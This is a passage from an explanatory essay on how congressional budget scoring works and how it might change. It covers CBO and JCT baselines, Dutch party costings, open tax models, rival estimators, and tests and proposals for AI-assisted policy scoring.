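Democrats replied that the government would have to borrow the money whichever baseline was used. They also argued that the 2017 law had met its limit only because the cuts expired, and that if the baseline then assumed the cuts would continue, no score would ever include the cost of the later years. Several groups that campaign for smaller deficits agreed, and warned that a future majority could create a programme for one year and then extend it at no scored cost.

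In an invented country, Congress is allowed to spend up to $1,500 billion over ten years on a tax cut that costs $200 billion a year. A permanent cut would cost $2,000 billion over that period, so Congress passes one that lasts seven years and makes it permanent when it expires.

| | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the seven-year cut | $1,400 billion | $1,400 billion |
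| Score of the extension, over the next ten years | $2,000 billion | Zero |
| Total in the two scores | $3,400 billion | $1,400 billion |
| Revenue lost over the 17 years | $3,400 billion | $3,400 billion |

Either baseline can be reasonable, depending on the question. Comparing a bill with current policy shows whether taxes will rise next year, and comparing it with current law shows how much Congress is adding to the debt. The Republicans' complaint about spending programmes also has some merit. But a scorekeeper that treats temporary tax cuts as permanent should, to be consistent, count their full cost when Congress first passes them, as CBO did in its second estimate of Build Back Better. The critics were right that switching baselines between the first law and the second leaves out some of the cost ($2,000 billion in the example).

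Republicans were no more attached to dynamic scoring, although some had long campaigned for it. The Dispatch reported that CBO's dynamic analysis raised the estimated cost of the House version of the bill from $2.4 trillion to $2.77 trillion. This did not persuade the bill's supporters that it was expensive. CBO expected some extra growth, but it also expected higher interest rates, which would add more to the cost of the debt than the growth would bring in.

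### Sarin's case against the conventions

Sarin, who worked at the Treasury under President Biden and helps lead the Budget Lab at Yale, thinks scoring distorts policy even when nobody manipulates it. She does not accuse the analysts of bias, and she believes policymakers trust them because they are neutral, not because their figures are right. But she thinks neutral analysts can still produce one-sided results if Congress asks them only about short-term costs.

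Sarin's example is President Biden's plan for universal preschool, which CBO estimated would cost $109 billion over a decade. Children who attend preschool may later earn more and pay more tax, but none of them will have jobs within those ten years. Sarin makes related arguments about spending on tax enforcement, which takes time to produce returns, and about highly skilled immigration, because conventional scores omit much of its effect on the economy. Scores also omit benefits that never reach the budget, such as a fall in child poverty.

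Suppose a preschool programme costs $10 billion a year. The first children start work in year 16 and pay an extra $1 billion a year in tax, and each later year group adds another $1 billion. The ten-year score is a cost of $100 billion with no return. In year 25 the extra tax covers that year's costs, and by year 45 the programme has paid for itself, ignoring interest. A legislator who sees only the ten-year score would not learn about these later returns. But estimating them requires predicting what today's infants will earn. If the extra tax were half as large, the programme would not pay for itself until year 66.

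This makes Sarin's proposal riskier than it first appears. Scorekeepers already have trouble showing that a ten-year score was right, and nobody could check a 45-year estimate until the analysts who made it had retired. Parties would have more reason to fight over the assumptions, and a partisan analyst could more easily hide a bias. Sarin recognises part of the problem and leaves open whether scorekeepers or another body should do the wider analysis. Using another body would keep the disputes away from the official score, but legislators could more easily ignore its findings.

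She also argues that the conventions make it harder to invest in children than to cut taxes for wealthy people and large corporations. It is plausible that they make investing in children harder, since the score leaves out the benefits of a programme that pays off after 20 years. The comparison with tax cuts is weaker. The tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 were scored as very expensive, and the fixed-economy rule also left out any growth they might bring. Republicans passed them anyway because they had the votes and were willing to borrow. Build Back Better failed because the Democrats needed Manchin's vote, and he thought the official score understated the bill's cost.

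### Dutch parties and their second manifestos

Parties in the Netherlands ask for scores that no law requires. Before general elections since 1986, the government's forecasting agency, CPB, has estimated how parties' plans would affect the budget and the economy. Its analysts question each party until vague promises become measures they can cost. Ten parties took part in 2021, with nearly 2,000 measures in total, according to CPB's *Charted Choices 2022–2025* (2021). Eight took part in 2023 and ten in 2025.

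CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) warns readers not to treat the results as forecasts. CPB largely ignores practical obstacles, and includes reforms that the next government could not finish in its term, because it wants to show what each party intends. It thinks the figures are most useful for comparing parties, since the direction and relative size of a policy's effects depend less on how the economy develops. These comparisons still need care. Government spending would rise by €77 billion by 2030 under the plans of Volt, a pro-European party, and by €21 billion under those of the VVD, a centre-right party. But €39 billion of Volt's increase is in social security, mainly because Volt would replace tax credits and existing benefits with a single household allowance. Money that people now keep through lower taxes would then count as government spending.

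CPB costs the measures that parties submit to it, not their published manifestos. The two can differ a lot, and when they do, a party can hardly treat the figures as a description of its manifesto. The manifesto of JA21, a right-wing party, set aside €12 billion for housing and infrastructure, but its submission included only €500 million. The manifesto also kept two public television channels, while the submission abolished public broadcasting. The party's leader, Joost Eerdmans, called the costing "a separate project" and said voters could easily compare it with the manifesto (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

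Other parties refuse to take part. In 2025 the far-right PVV, which was leading the polls, declined as it always had. Erasmus Magazine's *Calculations* reports that the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals also stayed out, and Jaspers's *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (2025) adds the far-right Forum for Democracy. DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023) reported that parties that refused in 2023 had called CPB's models "neo liberal" and said the models accounted only for money. The PVV won the most seats that year without a costing, so voters evidently do not insist on one.

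BBB, which began as a farmers' party, was one of the parties that stayed out of the costing in 2023. Mona Keijzer, a leading BBB politician, called it a ridiculous simplification of reality. She said every party in The Hague thought so, but none had the courage to stop. The following spring, BBB was negotiating to form a government with the PVV, the VVD and a new party, NSC. Of the four, only the VVD had submitted its plans to CPB, and the talks over money were going badly. *Onderhandelen kost geld (en dus ligt de formatie stil)* (2024), in Vrij Nederland, described this as unsurprising. Coalition talks can stall for many reasons, but these parties had to bargain without shared figures for each other's plans. BBB and NSC both took part in the costing for the first time in 2025.

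Parties also use the figures against each other. Frans Timmermans, who led the main left-wing alliance, attacked the VVD on television because CPB had found that the VVD's plans would push more than 150,000 people into poverty. Eric van der Burg, a VVD member of parliament, admitted that the full package would increase poverty, DutchNews.nl reported. It would have been awkward for him to blame the model, as parties that don't submit their plans do, because the VVD had submitted its plans to the same analysts as the other participating parties.

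### Belief, or a common referee?

Legislators might trust a scorekeeper to treat both parties alike without believing its figures are close to the truth. Football players similarly accept a referee they think is often wrong, as long as he makes the same mistakes for both teams.

Writing bills to fit the score requires the first kind of trust. A drafter who moves a tax deadline by two weeks relies on the estimators to apply the rules exactly, even though they know what she is doing. If she expected them to bend the rules for the other party, she could not plan around their estimate. Politicians who attack the scorekeepers in public still write bills to fit the score. EconoFact's *Has the day of the Congressional Budget Office come and gone?* (2017) recounts that in May 2017 the White House budget director, Mick Mulvaney, argued that Congress should not rely on CBO's scores. By December his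 party had trimmed its tax law to fit an official estimate.

The same conduct is poor evidence of the second kind of trust. Republicans in 2017 did not think their tax cuts would end after 2025, and JA21 did not plan to build only what it had told CPB. They wanted a number that would satisfy a rule or a journalist. This conduct does not prove disbelief either, since a drafter who thinks a score is perfectly accurate has just as much reason to add an expiry date.

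Belief in an estimate should be easiest to see when the estimate changes someone's mind despite having no procedural force. Manchin may be an example, because the estimate he preferred was not the one that counted under the Senate's rules. Members' private requests for research also suggest that they want to learn as well as win arguments. But such cases are few, and politicians' overall conduct fits the view that they accept a common referee much better than the view that they believe the numbers.

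Despite that acceptance, the Senate's majority changed the baseline in 2025 when the usual one was an obstacle. It did so publicly, and CBO published the result under both baselines, so anyone could see the $3.8 trillion difference. A change to an assumption inside the estimate, such as how strongly people respond to a tax rate, would have been much harder to notice, and the analysts would have had to make it.

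## Attempts to open and replicate the models

A changed assumption would be easier to notice if outside economists could rerun the agency's estimates. Legislators could ask someone who had followed the work instead of following it themselves. A party that suspected bias could hire its own experts to look for it, and the prospect of exposure might keep the agency's analysts careful. This requires public code, usable data and people with a reason to look.

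### What CBO publishes

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) opened a page on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in May 2020. CBO (2023) listed four repositories (folders of code with instructions) there. The page had only six in the summer of 2025 but 24 by the following spring, according to *A Good Start*, part of a series of articles criticising the scorekeepers. Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, had told the House Budget Committee that work on the 2025 tax and spending bill had slowed the releases, and he promised more in 2026.

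CBO counted 25 repositories in April 2026. Ten contain models that it released that February, including one for the budgetary effects of tariffs and one for the balances of the Social Security trust funds. Four others only prepare Medicare and Medicaid records for analysis.

CBO also published 51 data files in 2025 and answered 37 written questions that members sent after hearings. Its panel of economic advisers met twice. Outside experts commented on drafts of 11 reports and working papers, but none of these was among the 779 cost estimates CBO issued that year. Some explanations come too late to inform a vote. CBO's paper on how it estimated the 2025 law's economic effects appeared in February 2026, more than seven months after the law passed.

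Outsiders can rerun a few of CBO's results in full. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) gives as examples the main estimates from a 2019 report on financial regulation, the projections of private health insurance premiums, and CBO's reviews of its own forecasts, none of which is the score of a major bill.

### What outsiders still cannot follow

*A Good Start* credits CBO with "real, tangible progress" but argues that it has released only parts of a pipeline. With the tariff model, for example, an outsider can examine CBO's calculation of what a tariff would raise, but can't follow the result into CBO's wider budget projections or see how those projections change when the economy reacts. The public model of insurance premiums supplies growth rates to a larger simulation of health coverage, so rerunning it checks only one input to that simulation.

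Outsiders can see even less of the tax estimates. *A Good Start* calls the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), which produces most of a tax bill's score, a "black box". JCT describes its models in general terms. It has one each for individuals, corporations, and estates and gifts, and several for the whole economy. JCT staff treat every request as confidential and will not acknowledge receiving one, which they say protects their nonpartisan role. But they do post estimates that appear in public documents and those for tax bills about to reach a floor vote.

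Critics have long complained that the scorekeepers' models are closed. *Transparency in Revenue Estimating*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, judged CBO more willing than JCT or the Treasury to explain how it estimates revenue, though CBO produces few tax estimates. *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring* argues that JCT must open its conventional model before the next tax debate to restore confidence in its scores.

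### Proposals to open the models

The U.S. House of Representatives' *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025) would require CBO to publish every model it uses to estimate the effects of legislation, with enough detail about each estimate for an outsider to replicate it. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025 with 32 co-sponsors, including Cory Mills, who proposed removing CBO's director a year later. Members have introduced versions of the bill since 2017. Congress Docket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025), which tracks the latest version, lists no action since the House sent it to the Budget Committee.

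When the law forbids CBO to release data, the bill would instead require it to list the variables and publish their averages, standard deviations (a measure of spread) and correlations. CBO would also have to name the law that forbids disclosure and give a contact for whoever controls the data. Outsiders could invent records that match the published statistics and run CBO's code on them. This would help them find programming mistakes, but the result could be far from the real score.

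Suppose that in one group of eight taxpayers, four earn $60,000 each and four earn $140,000 each. In a second group of eight, one earns $20,000, six earn $100,000 each and one earns $180,000. Both groups have an average income of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $40,000. A 10 per cent tax on income above $150,000 would raise $3,000 from the second group and nothing from the first.

The bill covers only CBO, so JCT could keep its tax models closed. *A Good Start* wants Congress to extend it to JCT.

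Critics of the two agencies have also proposed a permanent ombudsman, who would ensure and certify that both withhold only legally protected data, and might eventually check their models and projections. With access to the confidential records, the ombudsman could come closer to a real audit than anyone working from public code. But legislators could not check the ombudsman's work either, so they would have to rely on the ombudsman's appointment, incentives and record, as they already do when judging CBO's director.

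In November 2025 Jodey Arrington, the Republican chair of the House Budget Committee, asked Swagel to agree to an independent audit of CBO. Arrington said CBO had never had one in 50 years, apart from financial audits. Swagel answered "I support that", according to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025). He added that the details would matter, and that the audit would need the right group to assess practices that CBO follows only because of its work on legislation.

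The idea had come up at a hearing in September 2024, according to Brady in *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers*. Members wanted outsiders to examine CBO's technology, software and modelling tools, not to criticise particular estimates. Such a review might find old software or a shortage of staff, but it would not recalculate any scores.

### Confidentiality, staff time and drafts

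CBO's main reply is that many of its models use tax records, health records or companies' private data, which it may not legally release. It says that it sometimes cannot release the model either, because users could work out the confidential inputs from its published projections. Suppose a model multiplies the number of prescriptions for a drug by a confidential price. If CBO projects spending of $200 million on one million prescriptions, anyone who has the model can work out that the price is $200.

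Where confidentiality is not an obstacle, CBO attributes the delay to a shortage of staff time. It has no separate transparency team, so analysts who prepare a model for outsiders have less time for estimates, and CBO already gets more requests from Congress than it can meet. Work on the 2025 bill explains only part of the delay, because CBO had added very little code in the year before that work began. Congress could solve the staffing problem with dedicated funding, which CBO has suggested. Critics have suggested that CBO start with the models for the largest bills and the regular reports.

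Representative Glenn Grothman asked whether CBO could publish preliminary estimates. He complained that committee members can be "operating in the dark" when they vote on a bill, because CBO doesn't have to produce its estimate until the committee has approved the bill. CBO replied that early figures are sometimes piecemeal and may not match the bill a member finally introduces, and that preparing them for the public would take more time and staff. It does give preliminary information about a public proposal to any member who asks. If opponents could also see the estimates for every private draft, drafters might stop asking for them.

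Open models could also make it easier to write bills to fit the score. A committee could run thousands of versions of a bill and choose the one with the lowest estimated cost, which would probably be one whose cost the model underestimates. Supporters of open models reply that drafters already adjust bills to fit the score by asking for one estimate after another, and that outsiders would help find a public model's weak spots.

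### Two open tax models compared

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) compared two open models, one from the Budget Lab at Yale and one from the Policy Simulation Library (PSL). Anyone can download their code, but the 2015 file of tax returns they use is restricted, and each user has to get a copy from the tax authority. PSL's model can also run on a public survey, but the results differ, and CRS recommends that version only for learning how the model works.

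CRS first compared the models with JCT's estimates of six "tax expenditures", the official term for revenue the government gives up through special deductions, credits and lower rates. It also listed figures from the Treasury and the Tax Policy Center, a research group. The estimates below are for 2026, in billions of dollars. The last row is a surtax, so its figures are revenue gains.

| Provision | Yale | PSL | JCT | Treasury | Tax Policy Center |
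|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rates on asset sales and dividends | 291 | 290 | 252 | 172 | 199 |
| Child tax credit | 136 | 143 | 128 | 91 | 132 |
| Tax credit for low-paid workers | 72 | 74 | 67 | 70 | 72 |
| Deduction for certain business owners | 70 | 62 | 76 | 68 | 76 |
| Deduction for state and local taxes | 60 | 56 | 60 | 52 | 54 |
| Surtax on investment income | 57 | 76 | 61 | none | 46 |

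Yale's model came closer to JCT than PSL's did on every provision except the first, where both were about 15 per cent above JCT's estimate. By 2029 that gap shrinks to 3 or 4 per cent, because both models project that the cost will fall while JCT's estimate hardly changes. For the child tax credit, the gaps widen to 10 per cent for Yale and 18 per cent for PSL.

JCT and the Treasury can both use confidential tax returns, but JCT's estimate is 47 per cent higher than the Treasury's for asset sales and dividends, and 41 per cent higher for the child tax credit. Different definitions may explain some of this. Even so, an outsider with access to the returns could arrive at a very different number from JCT's without either having made a mistake.

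CRS then ran 11 hypothetical reforms through both models. The table shows the effect on revenue over ten years, in billions of dollars, and the gap as a percentage of Yale's figure.

| Reform | Yale | PSL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top income tax rate to 39.6 per cent | +459 | +465 | 1% |
| Cut all income tax rates by 2 points | -2,894 | -2,927 | 1% |
| Tax asset sales and dividends like wages | +2,827 | +2,772 | 2% |
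| Limit the state and local tax deduction to $10,000 | +155 | +164 | 5% |
| Remove the limit on earnings that pay Social Security tax | +2,402 | +2,862 | 19% |
| Raise the income thresholds for the investment surtax | -65 | -79 | 23% |
| Enlarge the state and local tax deduction for couples and keep the higher limit | -528 | -651 | 23% |
| Cut the top rate on asset sales and dividends to 18 per cent | -220 | -122 | 44% |
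| Apply the investment surtax to more business income | +322 | +501 | 56% |
| Pay the childcare credit to people who owe no income tax | -20 | -7 | 62% |
| Enlarge the deduction for certain business owners | -199 | -67 | 66% |

The models produce nearly the same results for broad changes, such as those to income tax rates, but they differ by 19 to 66 per cent on the last seven reforms.

CRS traced much of the Social Security gap to one assumption. Yale's model holds total pay fixed, so when employers owe more tax, they cut wages and benefits by the same amount, with 85 per cent of the cut coming from wages. Lower wages bring in less income tax. The income tax loss is $412 billion in Yale's model and $37 billion in PSL's, which lacks this assumption. That difference accounts for about four fifths of the gap. CRS identified the assumption by reading Yale's code and talking to its staff, and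 outsiders could do the same with JCT's estimates if JCT published its code.

Open code was less helpful with the business deduction and the cut in the top rate on asset sales, where the two teams had filled in missing data differently. The code shows what each team assumed, but the information needed to judge between them is in tax returns that neither team can see. The models' estimates are close for taxing all asset sales and dividends like wages but differ by 44 per cent for the small cut in the top rate, so the models probably distribute a similar total differently among taxpayers.

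Both models project about 9 per cent less income tax over the decade than CBO does, partly because they leave out items such as taxes on estates and trusts. CRS explains that this does not invalidate their scores, because a score is the difference between the projections with and without the reform, and both projections leave out the same items.

### Rival estimators

CBO says it can rarely compare its cost estimates with anyone else's, because few other organisations focus on federal costs. Large tax bills are an exception. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, at the University of Pennsylvania, and the Tax Foundation, a right-leaning think tank, both publish conventional and dynamic estimates of them. The Budget Lab at Yale, which three former Biden administration officials founded in April 2024, also publishes its methods and code and looks at effects beyond the usual ten years, according to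 the Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*.

These groups disagreed about how the 2025 tax and spending bill would affect the economy. CBO's dynamic estimate of the House version's cost was higher than its conventional one. Penn Wharton also found that economic effects made the bill more expensive, while the Tax Foundation found that growth would recover part of the cost. In its model, the Tax Foundation assumes that foreign savers will finance new investment in America even when the government borrows more, so deficits do not crowd out private investment. Yale's lab, like CBO, expected deficits to raise interest rates, and estimated that this would add nearly $1,100 a year to mortgage payments by 2030.

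JCT's own models can also produce conflicting results. JCT estimated that extending the 2017 tax cuts would cost $3.4 trillion over ten years, and that growth would recover $372 billion of this, or 11 per cent. All three of its economic models showed small positive effects until 2029. After that, two showed large increases in investment and the third small decreases, according to Brookings. A legislator who saw only the $372 billion figure would not learn of this conflict.

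### When agreement means little

Several models may give similar answers because they share data, assumptions or code, though a legislator may think the teams have checked one another. The two open tax models start from the same 2015 returns, and Yale's assumption about fixed total pay resembles one that CBO and JCT make. Yale's lab also built a model using code that CBO had released for taxes on capital, as Representative Lloyd Smucker noted when he asked CBO to publish more. Public code helps outsiders find mistakes, but outsiders who reuse it can also copy a mistake without noticing.

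In the invented tax example, if three teams read the same research and all assume that taxable income will fall by 2 per cent, each will report a gain of about $234 billion. If income actually falls by 4 per cent, the gain is $168 billion, and all three estimates are $66 billion too high, however carefully the teams wrote their programs.

The value of a second estimate depends on how closely its errors track those of the first. Suppose two models are each typically off by $50 billion. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two is typically off by about $35 billion. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about $47 billion, and averaging a hundred such models would reduce that only to about $45 billion.

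CRS's figures may include a real example. Yale's and PSL's estimates for the lower rates on asset sales and dividends are both about $290 billion, and differ by less than half a per cent. A legislator who had only those two might feel sure of that figure, but the estimates from JCT, the Treasury and the Tax Policy Center range from $172 billion to $252 billion.

Agreement between estimators is stronger evidence when they have different data, methods and political sympathies. If the Tax Foundation and the former Biden officials at Yale both found a tax cut expensive, shared politics could not explain their agreement, though shared data still might. Legislators can often learn more from a disagreement, because it shows that at least one estimate is wrong and gives outsiders a reason to look for the cause. When JCT produced one of the estimates, outsiders can examine only the other estimator's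 code.

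## AI in policy scoring: tests, uses and proposals

An AI system could give a legislator a second estimate to compare with the official one, without a team of economists to build and run a model. If the official score was months away, she might rely on the AI's figure alone. AI's clearest successes so far are in calculations that have a right answer. A score also depends on judgement, which accounted for the difference between $95 billion and $300 billion for the invented tax bill.

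### Calculating one household's taxes

*TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave four language models all the information needed to work out federal tax returns for 2024 and checked their answers against those from ordinary tax software. Even the best models got fewer than a third of the returns right.

Models improved quickly after that. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests 46 AI models on 18 tax and benefit amounts for 100 American households. PolicyEngine, which builds open tax and benefit models, samples the households from survey data and applies the rules for 2026. The AI models get no software or search engine, so they rely on what they learned in training. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ranked first, with an exact-match score of 95.0 per cent at a cost of less than three cents per household. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 93.7 per cent.

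TaxCalcBench measures accuracy on whole returns and PolicyBench measures it on separate amounts, so their scores of a third and 95 per cent are not directly comparable. If a model gets each of 18 amounts right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all 18 right for 40 per cent of households. The true share is probably higher because mistakes tend to cluster. For example, one wrong income figure can make several later amounts wrong.

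The test's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.0 per cent with extended reasoning and 84.0 per cent when the required way of answering switched it off. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol but scored lower, at 90.6 per cent, so an office that switched to the newer model could have made its calculations less accurate.

PolicyBench's answer key comes from PolicyEngine's own model of the tax and benefit rules. If that model gets a rule wrong, an AI must make the same mistake to be marked correct. This is probably a small problem for ordinary income tax, where the law gives a definite answer that others can check.

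### From a household to a bill

A policy score differs greatly from a household's tax bill because it covers the whole country and accounts for how people react. A system that calculates individual households' taxes accurately can still get the total badly wrong if its errors are mostly in the same direction.

Suppose a bill creates a new tax credit. An AI calculates the credit correctly for 95 of every 100 households and makes it $800 too small for the other five. The average shortfall is $40 per household, which across about 130 million American households adds up to $5.2 billion a year, or $52 billion over a decade.

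Now suppose another AI is wrong by $500 for every household, but its errors are randomly too high or too low, with equal probability. In a sample of 100,000 households, these errors would mostly cancel out, typically leaving an average error of about $1.60 per household, or roughly $200 million a year nationwide. This AI would give a much better total than the one that is right 95 per cent of the time, even though it is never right for any household. An exact-match test would rank it lower because the test ignores the size and direction of each error.

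Some one-sided errors also cancel. If an AI omits $40 of income tax per household both with and without the bill, the score is still correct. The dangerous errors are in the provisions that the bill changes, and an AI is least likely to have seen newly invented provisions in training.

For an estimator with 100,000 tax returns to calculate, it makes more sense to have a language model write a program that applies the rules the same way every time than to have it work out each return from memory. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from the Beeck Center at Georgetown University, tested this approach on public benefits in 2024 and early 2025. It found that language models could help turn policies into code, but that policies with complex logic still required outside knowledge and human oversight. Those models are now old, and current ones probably need less help.

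Even perfect code does not settle how people will react to a policy. PolicyEngine's calculator has default elasticities for the effect of policy on working hours, and users can set their own. An AI running the calculator would have to choose between 2 per cent and 4 per cent, as human analysts do.

*HouseholdBench* (2026) comes a little closer to testing this part of the scorekeeper's job. One of its tasks uses a survey that asked Americans how changes in welfare benefits, unemployment benefits, payroll tax and income tax would affect their own households over the next year. The AI receives details of a respondent's finances, work and background, along with the state of the economy, and predicts their answer on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The simplest baseline always predicts no effect. An AI that did well on this task could predict who expects a tax rise to hurt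 them, but a scorekeeper needs to estimate how much less income those people would earn or report, which they may not know themselves.

### Finding and analysing data

Estimators also have to find data, decide what matters and notice when a result looks wrong. *From Simple to Impossible* (Lovin and Wallsten, 2025) tested whether six AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser, could get data from the US communications regulator's broadband database. On average, the agents succeeded 52 per cent of the time when they needed a single file, but they never succeeded when they needed several files or had to do a basic analysis. More specific instructions made little difference. Agents have since become far more capable, so these results mainly show how recently they failed at this work.

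An agent that can collect the data may still choose badly among the studies it finds. If it stopped at the first plausible one, it might use an elasticity of -0.2 when a longer search would have led it to -0.4. Its score for the invented tax bill would then be $66 billion too high.

### What Congress uses AI for

The Congressional Research Service has tried using AI to summarise bills, a task that looks easier than scoring them. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that it had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

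That figure is hard to reconcile with 95 per cent on PolicyBench, but the tests differ. The trial ran for two years, so some of its models were probably out of date by the end. A summary also has to meet all four standards at once, and judgments of relevance or objectivity are less definite than a tax calculation. The result is still a reason for caution about using AI output without an editor. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for a more specialised, confidential model and five data scientists and developers. The service plans to test five more products in fiscal 2027.

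Members and their staff already use AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" do, after one of her amendment summaries reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on House records, that about nine in ten identifiable dollars Congress spent on AI went to ChatGPT. If two offices ask AI about a bill and get the same figure, they may have asked the same model the same question, and it would repeat any mistake.

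In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, released a plan, prepared with an AI tool, for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The tool searches documents and drafts provisions to comply with the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike parts of a reconciliation bill that have no budgetary effect. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, called it the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool checks text against a rule and does not estimate its cost, so it does not produce AI policy scores. But drafters who find it useful would have reason to want a tool that produces them.

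### CBO's backlog

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) set up a working group on AI in April 2023 and began letting staff experiment with ChatGPT that July. CBO told Congress that all staff can now use two secure AI platforms for tasks such as writing code and documentation and summarising draft bills. It does not publish what the platforms cost. In its budget request for 2027, CBO includes them in a technology budget of about $8.9 million and promises further rules on how staff may use AI.

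In April 2026, CBO director Swagel told senators he hoped AI would let the agency "get deeper into the backlog and satisfy more members" (Roll Call, *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama*). The backlog has grown since then, according to CBO (2026) and Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Estimates published | Waiting at the end | Implied new arrivals |
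|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 263 | 282 | – |
| April to June | 248 | 353 | 319 |
| July to September | 314 | 395 | 356 |

The last column is the number of estimates published plus the growth of the waiting list since the previous row. This is approximate because it assumes that every published estimate came off the waiting list and that no bill left the list in any other way. On those assumptions, CBO needed to publish only 13 per cent more estimates in the third quarter to stop the list from growing. Even a modest saving of analysts' time could therefore make a visible difference to the list.

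Sarin cites complaints from both chambers that slow scores were holding up the 2023 farm bill. But AI would not shorten delays when analysts are waiting for new evidence. For example, one pending bill would change how Medicare pays for drugs that doctors administer, including some cancer treatments. CBO told Congress that it would learn from 2026, the first year of negotiated prices in another part of Medicare.

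### A tool inside an accountable office

CBO's current use of AI does not change who is responsible for its estimates. An analyst still prepares the estimate, the director answers for it, and members of Congress can question or dismiss him. The analyst and the director still meet the conditions that make it reasonable to trust experts whose work one cannot check, such as having a reputation to lose.

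Legislators' reasons for trusting scorekeepers apply less well if the analysts stop checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI drafts 100 estimates and five contain serious errors. An analyst who has just approved 19 good drafts may not look hard at the twentieth. If she redoes every draft, she catches more errors but saves little time. The sensible compromise is to check most closely where an error would do the most harm, and to have analysts choose the main behavioural assumptions before seeing the AI's. CBO's longer estimates already include a section on how the analysts reached the figure, which could also state what the AI did.

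Two Republican representatives, Glenn Grothman and Addison McDowell, asked whether CBO had considered an AI platform, trained on its data and models, that would give congressional offices informal preliminary estimates. CBO replied that it had not yet considered one. It said it would need data engineers, software and AI engineers and security experts to build the platform, and more money to maintain it. It would also have to prevent the platform from revealing confidential data. CBO offered to prepare a plan and a budget if Congress wanted one.

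The platform would give figures to members whom CBO now has to turn away, but those figures would carry CBO's name without any analyst having examined them. A member could say that "CBO's system" had found her bill affordable, and CBO would have to either defend the figure or explain why its own product was wrong.

### An unofficial competitor

Outside organisations can build AI-assisted models without asking Congress. RAND, a research organisation, used AI to break the federal tax code into small pieces and map how each provision applies to different kinds of taxpayers. The economist Jeffrey Wenger, who helps direct the project, describes it in RAND's *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026). Whether the project's results count as AI policy scores depends on how much of the later forecasting the AI does.

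RAND does not have to follow CBO's rules. If a bill cuts a tax for five years, CBO must assume that the cut then ends, but RAND can also estimate the cost of extending it. RAND can look further ahead too. One proposal would give workers whose employers offer no retirement plan a government plan with matching contributions. RAND found that the plan would pay for itself over 25 years, because people with savings would depend less on Medicaid in old age.

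A ten-year score would miss most of that benefit, but nobody can check RAND's result until about 2050. The result also depends heavily on how fast the savings grow. Wenger mentioned returns of 5 to 8 per cent a year. Over 25 years, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 at 5 per cent and $6,800 at 8 per cent.

Competition of this kind could improve official scores. When a rival's estimate differs from CBO's, members can ask the director a specific question, and CBO's analysts have more reason to explain their assumptions. Rivals could also serve people the official body does not serve. CBO gives priority to committees, and would need a significantly larger budget to meet every member's needs. British opposition parties could gain even more, because the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is not allowed to cost their plans.

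The case against competition is that legislators often use a shared score to settle disputes, and competing scores could make that harder. Suppose a bill will cost $100 billion, and five unbiased estimators are each typically wrong by $20 billion, with unrelated errors. On average, the lowest estimate will be about $77 billion and the highest about $123 billion. Supporters and opponents could each quote an honest estimate that suits them, and would have less reason to accept CBO's.

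Existing rivals, such as the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the Tax Foundation, have not had this effect. They are few, they concentrate on large tax bills and they have reputations to protect. A lobbyist with a chatbot can produce an estimate in an afternoon and redo it if the client dislikes the result. CBO's analysts might then spend their time rebutting weak estimates when they should be reducing the backlog.

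An AI competitor may also be less independent of CBO than it looks, because a model trained partly on decades of CBO reports may reproduce CBO's assumptions. Its agreement with CBO would then seem to confirm those assumptions. Competition is most likely to help when a named organisation takes responsibility for each estimate, publishes the assumptions and keeps a public record of its earlier estimates, including those that were badly wrong.

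### Scores with legal force

Congress could go further and use an AI's score to determine whether a bill meets its budget target. The attractions are speed and consistency. Anyone with the same version of the system, the same data and the same instructions could rerun a score, which is impossible with an analyst's judgement. Auditors could submit a bill twice, once with a Democratic sponsor and once with a Republican one, and see whether the score changed. In a week they might learn more about partisan bias than CBO's critics have learned from half a century of findings against interest, provided the system behaves the same way in tests as in real scoring.

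A repeatable score can still be wrong, because a fixed system that assumes the wrong elasticity will produce the same wrong number every time. Congress also cannot threaten an AI's career, so any penalty for a dishonest score has to fall on the people who run the system, and a company that wants government contracts may prefer to please the majority.

Control over the system would become as valuable as control over the baseline. A majority that disliked a score could switch to a newer version and call it an upgrade. On PolicyBench, changing a single setting changed one model's result by six points. The Senate's change of baseline in 2025 was visible, but a change of version or instructions could be invisible unless the law required the operators to publish it and run the old system alongside the new one.

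Such a step might not need a new law. Senate Republicans argued in 2025 that the Budget Committee's chair can decide which estimates to use. If they are right, a chair could try to adopt an AI's figure for a single bill.

### Drafters who can ask a thousand times

Congressional drafters already revise bills to fit the score, but they can try only so many versions because each estimate takes analysts' time. An AI scorer would largely remove that limit.

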